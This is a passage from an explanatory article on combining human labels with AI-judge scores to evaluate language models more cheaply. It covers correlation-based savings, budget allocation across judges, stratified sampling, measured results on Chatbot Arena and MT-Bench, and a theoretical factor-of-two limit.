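The labels can also help raise ρ. A judge's marks out of ten may predict human approval well but not linearly, for example if people reject nearly everything below seven. Ji and colleagues use the labelled answers to learn which human grade each judge score predicts, then use those predictions in place of the judge's original scores. They fit the predictions on one part of the labelled data and apply them to another, which protects against overfitting.

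### Several judges at different prices

With several cheap scores, ρ² is replaced by R², the share of variance in the human labels that the scores explain together. Suppose two judges each correlate at 0.5 with the human labels. Using one judge makes 100 labels worth 133. Adding the second raises this to 167 if the judges' scores correlate with each other at 0.25, but only to 136 if they correlate at 0.9. The smaller gain is more realistic for AI judges because their errors overlap heavily, as Li and colleagues found with their panel of 32.

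The best judges also tend to cost the most. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide a budget among them. The method uses a set of human-labeled answers to estimate how all the human and AI scores correlate. It then calculates how many further answers each combination of judges should grade, and with what weights, to minimize the variance within the budget. If the correlations are known exactly, no other method can guarantee a smaller error.

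One possible arrangement is a cascade, in which people grade a few hundred answers, a strong judge grades those and a few thousand more, and a weak judge grades the few thousand and a very large number of others. The weak judge's scores make the strong judge's average more precise, and the strong judge's scores do the same for the human average.

Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested the method in three experiments, each with 250 labelled examples. The experiments estimated how often people prefer one chatbot to another, the proportion of mathematical solutions without errors, and the factual accuracy of biographies of computer scientists. At every budget, the method had a lower error than human labels alone, any single judge, or all the judges used together on every item. It relied on the cheapest judge when the budget was small and used several jointly when it was larger.

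Paying for a better judge didn't always help. In the chatbot experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores correlated no better with human votes than those of the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Pro was never the best single judge. In the mathematics experiment, longer reasoning raised a judge's correlation with the right answers but didn't reduce its bias. The human labels remove that bias, but an evaluator who used the judge's average score alone would get a wrong estimate.

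The confidence intervals were less reliable than the estimates. With 10 labels, they contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Even with 250 labels, they contained it only about 94% of the time in the biography experiment at large budgets.

### How many answers people should grade

The formulas so far treat the judge's grades as free. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best proportion of answers to send to people when every answer also gets a cheap grade. If the cheap grades have already been rescaled to predict the human ones, their result becomes

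proportion = √((cheap price / human price) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²).

Substituting this into the variance gives the cost of a given precision, relative to using people alone:

relative cost = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(cheap price / human price))².

The table assumes that a human grade costs 100 times as much as a judge's.

| ρ | Answers people should grade | Saving in total cost | Saving if the judge were free |
|---|---|---|---|
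| 0.3 | 32% | 3% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 39% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 72% | 81% |

At this price ratio, a judge with ρ below about 0.2 isn't worth using. If the judge costs a tenth as much as a person, as a large model that reasons at length might, the threshold rises to about 0.57.

An evaluator can also have people grade more of the answers that the judge is likely to get wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance that a person grades an answer should be proportional to the judge's expected error on it (the square root of the expected squared error), up to a maximum of 1. Dividing each human correction by the chance that its answer was selected keeps the estimate unbiased. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses the same principle to plan a study, with more human ratings for the kinds of answer that the judge predicts poorly.

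In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 to within a typical error of 5 percentage points, using about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed. However, the expensive rater was a majority vote of ten Gemini evaluations, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. With human labels on a question-answering dataset, the method still beat human grading alone, but choosing answers for human grading by expected error was hardly better than choosing them at random.

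### Sorting answers before sampling

A simpler procedure gives most of the benefit. The evaluator sorts all the answers by judge score into ten groups, has people grade the same proportion of each group, and averages the groups' mean human grades, weighted by group size. This prevents the graded sample from having too many answers from the high-scoring groups by chance. The evaluator doesn't need to fit λ, and the estimate averages only human grades.

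In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested what more elaborate methods add to sorting answers into groups, using three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems. After the answers were sorted into ten groups, the best fixed correction with judge scores reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Sorting and correcting use largely the same information, so their gains can't simply be added together, just as the gains from two similar judges can't.

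Adapting the sample as labels came in had mixed results. Liu and colleagues first collected a pilot set of labels, then took more from groups where human grades varied most. The best version lowered the squared error for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference data, it helped in one of eight configurations. More precise scores for individual systems didn't always help identify the best system, so an evaluator who wants a ranking should check the ranking directly.

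### Savings measured with human votes

Zhou and colleagues measured ρ² on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, two datasets of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They averaged it over 121 model pairs in Chatbot Arena and 14 in MT-Bench, each with at least 100 votes. Three of the judges were reward models, which are trained to score answers. "Fine-tuned" means Zhou and colleagues also trained the judge on votes about other models in the same dataset.

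| Judge | Labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Labels saved, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

Even the largest saving implies a ρ of only about 0.5, which makes 100 votes combined with the cheap scores as informative as 133 votes without them. In repeated samples of votes, the error fell by almost exactly the amount ρ² predicted. An evaluator could therefore estimate the saving from a small pilot, though not precisely. With 100 votes and an observed ρ of 0.35, the 95% interval for the saving runs from 3% to 26%.

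On Chatbot Arena, a small judge fine-tuned on old votes did better than GPT-4, a bigger judge. The gain also held for models whose votes were left out of the training.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on these savings for answers that either pass or fail. If people label a random sample and the judge also gives only pass or fail, no unbiased method can make n labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. They also show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. In that case, the judge's grades can at most double the value of the labels, however many answers it grades.

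A judge that usually agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and the judge is right 90% of the time, so it makes 10 mistakes. At best, it rejects all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones. In that case ρ² is 0.44, and 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 180 labels alone. If the judge instead approves every answer, it is still right 90% of the time, but ρ² is zero and its verdicts don't reduce the number of labels needed.

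The limit is much tighter if the model knows everything the judge knows. On questions with two options, if the model is right wherever the judge is right, ρ² is at most 1/9, so 100 labels combined with the judge's scores give at most the precision of 112.5 labels alone.

Results on MMLU fit the theorem. The judge answered each question itself, and its answer served as the key. Adding the judge's grades cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The reduction was no more than half when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, even though the limit need not apply there because Llama 3 70B is the weaker model. Letting Llama 3.1 405B give probabilities instead of a single answer increased the reduction, but it stayed below half when the model being judged was the stronger Claude 3.5. For graded scores like these probabilities, Dorner and colleagues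 prove the limit only for prediction-powered inference.

The savings in human votes are also well below the limit, but they don't test it, because the theorem doesn't apply when a judge is right more often than the chatbot wins. Two evenly matched chatbots each win about half their comparisons, and the judge agrees with 68% of votes. The savings are small because the judges predict individual votes poorly. On MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4's grades nearly doubled the value of the labels for some models, far more than Zhou and colleagues' 11.9% saving would suggest. Much of the difference probably comes from what the judges had to predict. Dorner and colleagues took the majority of several experts' votes and dropped ties, which removes noise that no judge could predict, and they pooled each model's comparisons with strong and weak opponents.

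Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 40% of the budget, a gain of a factor of 2.5, which is above the theorem's limit of two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they sent difficult comparisons to the expensive rater more often instead of sampling at random. Their cheap rater had also learned to imitate the expensive one, so it may have been right in a larger share of comparisons than GPT-4 won. Sampling by topic seems less likely to exceed the limit. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude separately on each of MMLU's 57 subjects, the gain was below a factor of two in every subject.

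The limit is most likely to apply to a newly released model, which may be better than any available judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make the labels up to four times as valuable, and one that makes a tenth as many could make them up to twenty times as valuable. Large savings in evaluating the best models are therefore possible mainly where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there are enough old labels to train a specialised judge.
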